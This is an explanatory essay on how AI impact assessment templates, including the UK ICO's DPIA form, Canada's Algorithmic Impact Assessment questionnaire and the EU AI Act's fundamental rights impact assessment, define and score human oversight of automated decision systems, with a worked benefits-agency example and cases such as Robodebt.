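# How impact assessment templates define human oversight of AI, and what they miss

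## Impact assessment templates and the meaning of human oversight

An impact assessment studies how a project is likely to affect people or their surroundings. The organisation behind the project usually carries it out before going ahead. *Assembling Accountability*, a comparison of assessment practices by the New York research institute Data & Society, describes the process as documenting an undertaking, evaluating its possible effects and assigning responsibility for them. An impact assessment template is the set form or questionnaire an organisation uses to do this. Governments, standards bodies and companies now publish templates for AI systems. These include, as standard, a question about human oversight, meaning the arrangements by which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it.

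### From environmental review to AI

Impact assessment began in environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 was the first federal statute to use the "impact statement" approach, according to a guide of the same name from the Administrative Conference of the United States. Before a federal agency takes a major action that significantly affects the environment, a "responsible official" must write a detailed statement covering the expected impact, unavoidable harms, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and the resources the project would permanently use up. The agency must consult other agencies and publish their comments with the statement.

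Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist who testified to the Senate in 1969, had urged Congress to create an "action-forcing" mechanism. The Act forces agencies to write the statement but does not oblige them to pick the greener option, as the Supreme Court held in 1980. The Court took the same position in an 8–0 decision on 29 May 2025 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court sets tighter limits on NEPA reviews*, describes the law as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". For decades, though, agencies frequently lost lawsuits over missing or inadequate statements, and courts then blocked their projects until the paperwork was right.

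Other fields borrowed the idea and changed it. US federal agencies write privacy impact assessments when they launch or change a process that handles personal information, and they must publish them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) introduced data protection impact assessments, which cover risks to people's rights and which companies don't have to publish. Companies also commission human rights impact assessments, often after harm has occurred, as Nike did following allegations of child labour in its supply chain.

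Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, drew on all four traditions to propose an assessment for the automated systems of public agencies. An agency would assess its own system, tell the public about it before acquiring it, take comments, give outside researchers access, and let people challenge a bad assessment or a harmful use. They wanted agencies to tell the public early because an agency can still negotiate or walk away before it signs a contract. They also wanted the assessment to cover systems that agencies acquire without buying them. Palantir, for example, had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

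Many more templates followed, and *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on responsible AI work inside companies, refers to "an abundance" of templates and frameworks. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno list examples from governments (including Canada's questionnaire), standards bodies such as ISO, and companies such as Microsoft and Meta. They also cite a 2023 review of 38 methods, which found that most examine effects on the people concerned but differ widely in detail and process. Some emphasise public disclosure and others internal compliance, so not all have adopted the outside scrutiny that was central to the 2018 proposal. The questions are still changing, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds one about how autonomous the system is.

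### One form, from blank to approved

Suppose a benefits agency that pays housing support has bought a model that flags claims for refusal. The company that built the model is the developer, and the agency is the deployer because it uses the model in its own work. The model flags about 600 claims a week, and four caseworkers will handle them.

This agency is invented, but its form follows the data protection assessment form of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The University of Roehampton's *DPIA template* (2018) is a blank copy of the ICO form. A project manager at the agency first describes the system, its purpose and the people it affects. She then fills in a table of risks. In the first column she enters "refusal of an eligible claimant", which she considers a high risk. In the next column, for options to reduce or eliminate the risk, she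 writes, "A caseworker reviews every flagged claim before a refusal goes out, and can override the model." Under "effect on risk" she can choose eliminated, reduced or accepted, and she picks reduced. She rates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the measure, as medium.

The last step is the sign-off. ICO's *Step 7* has one line for the name of whoever approves the measures and another for whoever approves the residual risks. The agency's head of operations signs both. The form also has space for advice from the data protection officer, the employee who monitors compliance with data protection law. Under ICO's *How do we do a DPIA?*, the officer advises on whether the work can go ahead, and the organisation records its reasons if it does not follow the advice. In this case the officer recommends checking the caseworkers' workload first. The model goes live after the head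 of operations overrules her, writes "existing staffing is adequate", and names a manager to keep the assessment under review.

Under the ICO's rules, an organisation that accepts a high residual risk must consult the regulator before it starts. The project manager's sentence about the caseworker lowered the risk rating from high to medium, so the agency did not have to consult the regulator. Nobody had to show that the review would work. The table also has no column for workload. Split among four caseworkers, 600 flags a week is 30 each per day, which allows 15 minutes per flag in a seven-and-a-half-hour day with no other duties.

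Still, the form's questions were fixed, so the project manager could not leave out the awkward ones. Skoric and colleagues argue that without adequate norms, developers may put their own interests ahead of a useful assessment, and that templates limit their discretion by setting the process. The form also recorded what the agency expected. If an eligible family loses its home next year, an investigator can read those expectations and see that the agency overruled a warning about workload. The form recorded names too, so someone has to answer for the decision.

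The value of the names depends on who is entitled to ask questions. Data & Society borrow a definition of accountability from the social scientist Mark Bovens, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and impose consequences. In the benefits agency, the actor and the forum work in the same building, which Data & Society list as one of the ways assessments fail. Another weakness is that assessments record impacts, which Data & Society define as measurable proxies for harms, such as the share of refusals that are wrong. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) write that "assessing impacts does not necessarily mean addressing harms". An organisation can manage the share of wrong refusals on paper and do little about the actual harm, which is eviction.

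### Human oversight, in the loop and on the loop

The project manager's sentence describes human oversight, but researchers and regulators use that term to mean more than having a person present. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to assign people, train them, and give them the means to monitor and intervene. The paper judges oversight effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. It warns that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

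The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, uses a similar definition in its self-assessment list for those institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It adds a caution relevant to the benefits agency: oversight cannot make up for a bad system, and a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes should not go into production until it is fixed.

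Discussions of human oversight often describe a person as "in the loop" when no output takes effect until the person has acted on it, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. The agency could have put a caseworker in the loop by holding the refusal letter until the caseworker presses "confirm", or on the loop by sending the letter after two days unless the caseworker stops it.

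Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. No decision is made without the contribution of the person in the loop, whereas the person on the loop can prevent or change a decision that would otherwise go through. Older scales of automation treat the move from "the computer acts if the human approves" to "the human has a limited time to veto" as one more small step. Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because doing nothing blocks a decision that needs approval but lets through one that is only subject to veto. If a caseworker falls ill, for example, every letter is held up under the first design and none under the second.

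People on the loop can also intervene at different times. A supervisor at the agency might watch the queue and pull out a doubtful letter. An analyst might study the month's refusals and have the flagging threshold moved. A policy team might decide in advance that the model must never flag certain kinds of claim. Only the supervisor can stop a particular claimant's refusal once it is in the queue. Refusals can still be stopped after a week's wait, as long as someone properly reviews the letters before they are posted.

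Baum and Laux use these distinctions to argue that a person can be a required step in a decision and still provide no oversight. A person is in the loop if the output depends on something they do, even a click. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor the system consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. A caseworker who confirms every flag without judging any of them is in the loop but is not an overseer, so a well-prepared person on the loop may protect claimants better than a perfunctory one in it. This seems right, and it means that readers cannot tell from the statement "a caseworker reviews every flagged claim" whether there is oversight.

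They also define oversight as being on the loop, because a person whose action the process needs is part of the process, not outside it. That definition may be too strict. A caseworker who both takes part in the process and oversees it has two roles in tension, but if she reads the file and stops a wrong refusal, she has prevented a harm in either role. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats review before an output takes effect as potentially the most consequential kind of oversight. The point about empty clicks holds without the stricter definition, and so does the practical advice that somebody independent should check the pattern of decisions from higher up when the only plausible overseer is the person already in the loop.

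The most common explanation for perfunctory human approval is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. The EDPS observes that if a caseworker accepts a flag mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

### What would have to be true

The head of operations approved a statement about what four people would do roughly 30,000 times a year, before any of them had done it. The oversight entry in an assessment template records a promise about how people will behave. What would have to be true for them to keep it?

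The EDPS takes four necessary conditions from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It separately asks organisations to allow enough time for review. Its checklist breaks such demands into items that an organisation can tick off. In plain words, and for the benefits agency, they come to this:

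1. The reviewer has the authority to reject a flag. The job description states it, and a caseworker who uses the power, or halts the whole system over a suspected fault, suffers no reprisal.
2. The reviewer has the skill. Caseworkers know the benefit rules, and their training has included cases in which the model failed.
3. The reviewer has the information. The screen shows the claimant's file and the grounds for the flag as well as a score.
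4. The reviewer has the time. There is a limit on the number of claims per shift, and other tasks do not eat into the review.
5. The reviewer notices errors. When a flag is wrong, the caseworker sees that it is wrong.
6. The reviewer can act before harm is done. The override works, and the caseworker reaches it before the refusal has taken effect.

Poland's public employment service failed on several of these at once. Between 2014 and 2019 it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Client advisers could override the algorithm. According to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Even so, an assessment form could have truthfully recorded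 that a human adviser had the final say.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, failed differently. It compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices and, according to the EDPS, in theory had the power and understanding to override them. Many processed them without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The research behind the EDPS's conditions includes intentions because authority to override a decision has little effect when the employer doesn't want staff to use it.

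The six conditions require different kinds of evidence. An outsider can check whether caseworkers have the authority, skill, information and time they need by looking at job descriptions, training records, screens and staff rotas, and the agency can supply any that are missing. Whether an override comes soon enough depends on how fast the system acts, which is measurable. Only what caseworkers do when a flag is wrong shows whether they notice errors, so a form completed before launch cannot include this evidence unless the agency has already tried out the arrangement.

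## How Canada's questionnaire turns a risk score into required human involvement

A Canadian federal department has less freedom than the project manager at the benefits agency, who wrote her own sentence about the caseworker and picked her own risk rating. The department's answers to a fixed questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, produce a total score that determines whether a person must make the final decision.

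The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees how federal departments are managed, maintains the questionnaire. Departments must complete it under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which covers about 97 federal institutions and the systems they have built or bought since April 2020. The directive applies to administrative decisions, which are decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes systems used when an officer makes the final decision, even if the software only summarises a client's file for the officer. The directive does not cover systems that apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, national security systems, or the systems of the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own statute.

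### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official page for the questionnaire, sets out the scoring. There are 65 risk questions. Those about data can add up to 55 points and those about the decision's impact up to 52. The remaining points come from questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions cover mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to manage the risks. The calculation then runs as follows:

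1. Add up the risk points. This is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add up the mitigation points, with a maximum of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave the raw score alone.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169 and read off the level, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact).

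Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs at least 62 mitigation points to get the 15% deduction, and additional points don't increase it. The deduction can lower a project by at most one level, and only if its score is in the lower part of a band.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. They publish the second version on the government's open data portal and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

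### What each level requires of people

The level determines which requirements apply from Appendix C of the directive. In the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rows that concern people come to this:

| Level | Score | Who decides | Staff training | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system may decide without direct human involvement | None | None |
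| II | 26–50% | The system may decide without direct human involvement | Documentation on the system | None |
| III | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision, with specific points for intervention along the way | Documentation and completed courses | Deputy head (the department's top official) |
| IV | 76–100% | Same as Level III | Documentation, recurring courses and a check that staff completed them | Treasury Board (a committee of ministers) |

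The Secretariat has since amended the directive. Its draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between Levels II and III but described in more detail what people do on each side. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and could override the system's decisions. At Levels III and IV, they would also review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". The draft added some training at every level and made an assistant deputy minister responsible for approving systems at Levels I and II. It also proposed a duty to document overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and to use them to find and correct problems.

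That last proposal matters because a department that studies its overrides, rather than only permitting them, can learn where the system goes wrong, though the log will contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

### A project that scores 95

If a Canadian federal department used the housing benefit model from the previous section and its answers added up to 95 risk points, it would score 56% of 169. That is Level III, so a caseworker would have to make the final decision on each claim. If the department also earned 62 mitigation points, it could deduct 14.25 points from its risk score. The new score of 80.75 is 48% of 169, or Level II, so the model could refuse claims without a caseworker.

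Under the 2023 text, the department also no longer needs to give staff training courses or get the deputy head's approval. It still needs a peer review by an outside expert, because the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires one at Levels II, III and IV. Under the 2024 draft, employees would keep the power to override, but nobody would have to look at a claim before the refusal went out. The person required in the loop at Level III would become, at most, a person on the loop. Baum and Laux consider that a change of kind, and here it results from a difference of eight percentage points. Any raw score from about 86 to about 100 would produce the same drop.

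The department could keep its four caseworkers. If it dropped them later, that would arguably change how the system functions, and the department would have to update the assessment. The switch from partial to full automation may or may not add enough points to bring back Level III.

The Secretariat also states that although the directive's measures are meant to reduce risk, "their implementation does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This is compatible with the deduction for mitigation because departments answer the mitigation questions before they have a level, and those answers help to set it. The measures in Appendix C are then determined by the level. A department at Level III therefore cannot assign a caseworker to make the final decisions, as Level III requires, and then declare itself Level II on that basis without completing a new assessment.

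But the department has to complete a new assessment before launch anyway, and some of the mitigation questions ask about the required measures. For example, from Level II upwards the directive requires a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how a project affects different groups of people. One mitigation question asks about this analysis, and another asks about staff training. A department could begin at Level III with 58 mitigation points, carry out what Level III requires, report it in the second assessment, score more than 62 points and launch at Level II. Nothing in the published scoring rules prevents this. The official statement is correct about any single assessment, but it offers less protection across two.

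### The questions about people

The full wording of the questionnaire appears in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). These are the questions that bear directly on the human role:

| Question | Subject | Part of the form |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Full automation, or partial automation that supports an officer | Risk |
| 8.2 | The system's role in the decision, in the department's own words | Risk |
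| 8.3 | Whether the system makes decisions or assessments that need judgment or discretion | Risk |
| 8.4 | Major effects on the number of staff or their roles | Risk |
| 8.7 | Whether the system does something that no human currently does | Risk |
| 12.3.1 | A process for logging overrides | Mitigation |
| 12.8 | Whether the audit trail shows who the authorised decision-maker is | Mitigation |
| 12.9 | A way for users of the system to give feedback | Mitigation |
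| 12.17 | Processes to ensure that the decision-maker is impartial and ethical in using the system | Mitigation |
| 12.17.1 | Training on appropriate use and on automation bias | Mitigation |

A few other questions come close, such as those about a non-automated fallback for long outages (5.8), the system's ability to give reasons (12.6) and a way for clients to challenge a decision (12.10).

Question 8.1 has only two possible answers, and one of them, "partial automation", includes very different systems. It applies to a system that gives an officer a summary, and also to one that makes most of the intermediate decisions and leaves the final decision to the officer. The department can explain the difference in the free-text answer to Question 8.2. The score does not determine whether the officer's part would pass a legal test of meaningful involvement.

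An older version of the form, 0.10.0, had one question on whether people could override the system and another on whether the department logged overrides. The 2025 wording keeps only the question about the log, so a department can describe how it records overrides without confirming that officers can make them. The Secretariat may have thought the older question redundant, since its draft directive would let people override the system at every level.

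The larger gap concerns the conditions officers work under. The mitigation questions in sections 11 to 13, on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, do not cover the time a reviewer has for each case, the caseload or the share of errors that reviewers catch. Question 12.19 covers monitoring of the system's performance but not the reviewer's. Question 8.4 requires only a yes or no, so a department that expects to halve its staff doesn't have to state how many cases each remaining officer will handle.

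Other parts of the form cover speed in detail. Departments list their service standards and performance targets, report how well they meet them, and predict how the system will help. Reducing a backlog is the first option on the list of reasons to automate. Australia's Robodebt scheme had shown how volume targets can undermine a review that exists on paper. A department could give reviewers 15 minutes per file or 15 seconds and get the same score on this form.

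### When the answer is unknown

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to "select the lowest score option" when they do not know the answer to a question. It gave the same instruction in an earlier edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, when the form had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions.

This rule is cautious for mitigation, because a department that doesn't know whether it will log overrides gets no credit for doing so. For risk it has the opposite effect, because the lowest score means the least risk. A department that cannot tell whether the effects of a refusal are reversible would choose "reversible". If such choices lowered the 95-point project's score by 12 points, it would score 83, or 49%, and fall in Level II without any mitigation.

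The rule has some merit because departments first fill in the form when a project has barely begun. If every unknown counted as the worst case, many harmless projects might start at Level III. Departments can correct their answers in the second assessment, and the Secretariat tells them to have documents ready in case someone asks for evidence. Some questions also allow a more careful answer, such as "unsure" with an explanation when the form asks whether the training data is biased.

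Still, the instruction also applies to the second assessment, and by then "unknown" often means that nobody has looked. The current rule discourages departments from finding out. Scoring unknown risks at the highest option before launch would be safer and would give departments a reason to investigate.

### What published assessments say about human review

Employment and Social Development Canada runs the country's employment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, the department has to recalculate the benefit. These recalculations have generated about 300,000 tasks a year since 2013 and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to sort the backlog of old claims into those whose benefit rate would go up, go down or stay the same. It could then close the tasks predicted to leave the rate unchanged, and officers could concentrate on the rest.

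Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave the model a raw score of 30 and put it at Level I. The mitigation score of 29 did not reduce the raw score. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which had different questions, so the 30 cannot be compared with today's maximum of 169. At Level I, the directive required no human involvement in individual decisions, no peer review, no training and no notice to claimants.

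The department nonetheless described some human review. Agents would make random spot checks on claims that the model predicted would stay the same, and officers would do the recalculation if a claimant asked about the file. The department answered yes to the questions on overriding the system and logging overrides, which earned three points. It answered no when asked whether the system could give reasons for its outputs and whether users had a way to give feedback.

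Random checks can be a good form of oversight because an agent can redo the calculation without knowing how the model reached its result, and the results could show how often the model is wrong. But the assessment doesn't specify how many claims agents would check or what error rate would make the department stop using the model. Otherwise, a claim reaches a human only if the claimant asks about it, and the claimant may not know there is a reason to ask.

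The assessment also puts the model's accuracy at 90% when it identifies claims whose benefit would stay the same. This could mean that 90% of the claims the model labels "no change" have no change, in which case one in ten closed recalculations would be wrong and some of those claimants would be owed money. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that have no change, which would not show how many of the closed ones are wrong. The department described the worst case as a claimant who is due a higher rate but whose claim the model marks as unchanged. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact".

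The department had to justify its ratings in writing, but its explanations added little. It used the same paragraph, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, to explain why the effects would be brief, why the effects on people's rights would be small, and why the effects on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy would be small. The ratings received the same points as they would have with a real explanation.

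Two other assessments concern federal pay. Public Services and Procurement Canada assessed a prototype assistant that advises and informs agents working through a backlog of pay cases. The prototype scored Level II in its design phase, so the directive did not require a human to make the final decision. Agents still close the cases themselves because the department designed the tool to support them in that role.

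In March 2026 the department published an assessment of a related tool, the Compensation Virtual Assistant. According to the assessment's catalogue entry, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026), the assistant checks pay advisers' queries against approved policies and writes summaries with links to the original documents. The links help with oversight because an adviser can open the collective agreement and see whether the summary is right. But the expected benefit is that advisers will spend less time searching through those documents, and they save the most time when they don't follow the links.

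### Is a score the right way to decide?

The main argument for scoring is that controls should be proportionate to risk. A search tool for pay advisers shouldn't need the same controls as a model that refuses housing benefit, and officers who must approve trivial outputs have less time for serious ones. Scoring also makes a department's obligations depend on how it describes its project. The benefits agency could rate its own safeguard, whereas a Canadian department whose project reaches Level III has to leave the final decision to a human, even if its managers think existing arrangements are adequate.

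A second advantage is that the assessments are published. When a member of Parliament asked about automated systems in 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada could reply in *CIMM* with a table of seven published assessments and their impact levels. The Open Government Portal lists the border agency's assessment of its Remote Reporting programme, a smartphone app with facial recognition, as both a document and machine-readable data. The criticisms of the employment insurance assessment above were possible only because the department had to publish its answers.

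Asking every project the same questions also makes projects easier to compare, at least within one version of the form. The software behind the Government of Canada's online questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, is open source, so an outsider can enter a department's published answers and check the arithmetic.

Because the questionnaire adds up points, low scores in some areas can offset high scores in others. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 paper by the government team that developed the questionnaire, called scoring "currently our greatest challenge". Suppose a system gets the maximum for impact (52) and for the type of decision (8), and nothing in the other four areas. Its effects are as severe and lasting as the form can record, yet it scores 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. A real project would get some points in the other areas,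 but it would need about 26 to reach the level at which a human must decide. The directive describes Level IV decisions as having very high, irreversible and perpetual effects, but the score can put such a decision at Level II because the data is simple and the algorithm is easy to explain.

The people who want the project to go ahead also do the scoring. Users of the online form (version 0.10.0) can see the impact level and running scores, keep their answers on their own computers, and are invited to use the form as many times as they need. This helps honest teams understand their project, but it also lets a team with 60 mitigation points change its answers until it reaches 62. Peer review might catch an implausible answer, but Level I projects don't need one, so a department that underestimates its risks enough to score Level I also avoids the outside expert who might have noticed.

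Even when the questionnaire assigns the correct level, much about the required human involvement remains undefined. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told a parliamentary committee that people who tried to apply it were looking for "the bar that they'd need to meet", and that nobody had developed one. Her testimony, on openparliament.ca, was about the directive's requirements in general, but it applies well to human involvement. Level III requires a human to make the final decision, but a caseworker with 600 files and a "confirm" button may satisfy that wording.

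The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) traces how the Secretariat has revised the criteria and scoring. It also reports that an official acknowledged the assessments vary in quality, and notes that departments do not have to work with the Secretariat's team when they complete one. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat set out to "increase and verify" compliance and proposed that departments submit a signed report. AIGS Canada, which campaigns on AI governance, went further in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Using nuclear power and aviation as models, it called for stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring and mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

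These proposals would improve the evidence behind a score, but they would leave in place the 15% deduction, the hardest part of the scheme to defend. Departments can earn mitigation points for publishing data, consulting colleagues and keeping a change log. These steps are worthwhile, but none of them enables a person to stop a wrongful refusal. In version 0.10.0, the power to override and the log of overrides were worth three points together. If the current weights are similar, a department could lack both and still qualify for the deduction, since it can miss 15 of the 77 points. The Secretariat could keep the deduction for matters such as approval and use the raw score alone to decide whether a human must make the final decision. The 95-point project would then keep its caseworkers, though the department would still not have to show that they had time to read the files.

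## How free-text templates have organisations describe their oversight

Canada's questionnaire turns most answers into points. In other templates, the organisation describes its oversight in its own words. The European Union is preparing to make one such template compulsory for public bodies, banks and insurers that use certain AI systems.

The EU AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness or job applications. Three of its articles deal with human oversight. Article 14 covers how the developer builds the system, Article 26 covers the people the deployer assigns to oversee it, and Article 27 covers what some deployers must write down before they start using it.

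### From the stop button to the written description

Under Article 14, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
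3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The developer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. All five concern what the system makes possible. If the housing benefit model came with a clear explanation of each flag, a working override and a warning about automation bias, its developer would have done most of what Article 14 requires, whatever the caseworkers then did. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether a warning changes how people review.

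Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions for use, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed. The article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and does not mention time or caseload. A regulator could read "support" as including enough time to review each case, but a deployer could read it as meaning only access to a help desk.

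*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but relaxed Article 4, on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators considered the older duty too heavy, especially for small companies. The change matters less for reviewers of high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires them to have the training their role demands.

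### Who has to file, and from when

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for every use on the Act's list of high-risk uses except critical infrastructure. Any deployer must also carry out a FRIA if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applications with AI is using a high-risk system but does not have to carry out a FRIA.

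The amended article, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces in full, lists six things the assessment must contain:

- the processes in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use the system;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups, in light of what the developer has disclosed;
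- a description of how it will put human oversight into practice, in line with the developer's instructions for use;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

Article 27 covers human oversight only in its fifth item, which requires a description of the oversight measures and ties it to the developer's instructions. The Act defines these instructions as the information a developer gives deployers about matters such as the system's intended purpose and proper use, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A deployer can therefore satisfy the fifth item by explaining how it will carry out what the instructions recommend. The item does not repeat Article 26's wording on competence, training and authority, or require evidence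 that the measures work.

In similar cases, the article also lets a deployer rely on an earlier FRIA or an assessment by the developer. This saves work when ten municipalities buy the same product, but it works poorly for the oversight item, because a developer cannot know how many caseworkers each municipality has.

After the assessment, the deployer sends the completed template to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment, so the deployer does not have to wait for a reply. The Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for deployers' breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27, so the penalty for a missing FRIA depends on national law.

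Still, a regulator outside the organisation receives a copy of the document, whereas the benefits agency judged its own data protection assessment. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can get the document from the regulator when their work requires it. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, which is less than Canadian departments have to publish.

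Deployers must comply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months after the original date of 2 August 2026. The European Union says it postponed the date because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

Systems already in use get more time. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring model before December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will not apply to it until the model's design changes significantly, which may never happen. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. So if the benefits agency were in an EU country and launched its model in November 2027, it could run the model for more than two and a half years without a FRIA. If it launched in January 2028, it would normally need a FRIA first, although it might still benefit from the delay if the developer had put the same model on the market before December 2027, because a recital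 to the amending regulation counts from the first unit of a "type and model". The FRIA duty applies to the first use of a system, so it is unclear how it will work in 2030 for systems that have been running for years.

### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to complete. Its AI Office developed the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, according to the announcement, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft follows the structure of Article 27(1), with questions on each part. A draft explanatory notice covers which deployers must carry out an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the developer's.

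Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. Once the Commission finalises the template, deployers will have to use it for their FRIAs and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The Commission will also turn it into an automated tool on its information platform for the AI Act.

The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the draft on one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, it may select a group balanced by area of use, type and size of deployer, and member state.

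ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, asked for the public to have a say in the questionnaire, and the consultation allows this. It also asked for guidance to accompany the template, and the explanatory notice provides some. ENNHRI further recommended that the people who carry out FRIAs have expertise in fundamental rights or get help from someone who does. Article 27 does not require this, but a recital to the Act suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

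The 2026 amendments also let deployers reuse material from a data protection impact assessment. Where that assessment already meets one of the duties in Article 27, the deployer can refer to the relevant part or include it in the FRIA, and the template must allow for this. The benefits agency could therefore copy its sentence about the caseworker from the first form into the second. This avoids pointless repetition, but a weak answer then counts for two assessments, and the second regulator learns nothing beyond what was in the first form. In a press release from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025), director Sirpa Rautio welcomed simpler regulation, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights".

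### Where other templates put oversight

Several organisations had published templates or methods before the Commission did. They differ in where they place human oversight, which affects what an answer about it has to do.

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines the data protection and fundamental rights assessments in one 64-page document. Only the last five pages are specifically about fundamental rights, and they consist of a planning questionnaire and risk tables. The index has no heading for human oversight. The nearest heading is the right not to be subject to automated decisions, which comes under data protection.

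The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Catalan tables work out the likelihood of harm from probability and exposure, and its severity from gravity and the effort needed to reverse it. For the benefits agency, human review mainly affects the likelihood, because an eviction is just as grave and hard to undo whether or not a caseworker looked at the file beforehand.

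How much the review lowers the likelihood depends on how many errors the caseworkers catch. Suppose 60 of the 600 weekly flags are wrong. If caseworkers catch 80% of these errors, 12 eligible claimants are refused each week, and if they catch 20%, 48 are. An agency that hasn't measured how many errors its caseworkers catch has to base its likelihood rating on a guess.

In October 2026 the Catalan data protection authority released free software for these assessments. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that it rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Software can make the ratings consistent, but it cannot supply the missing catch rate. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), which advises EU-funded researchers but has no official status, recommends the same order of work, with planning and scoping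 before risk analysis.

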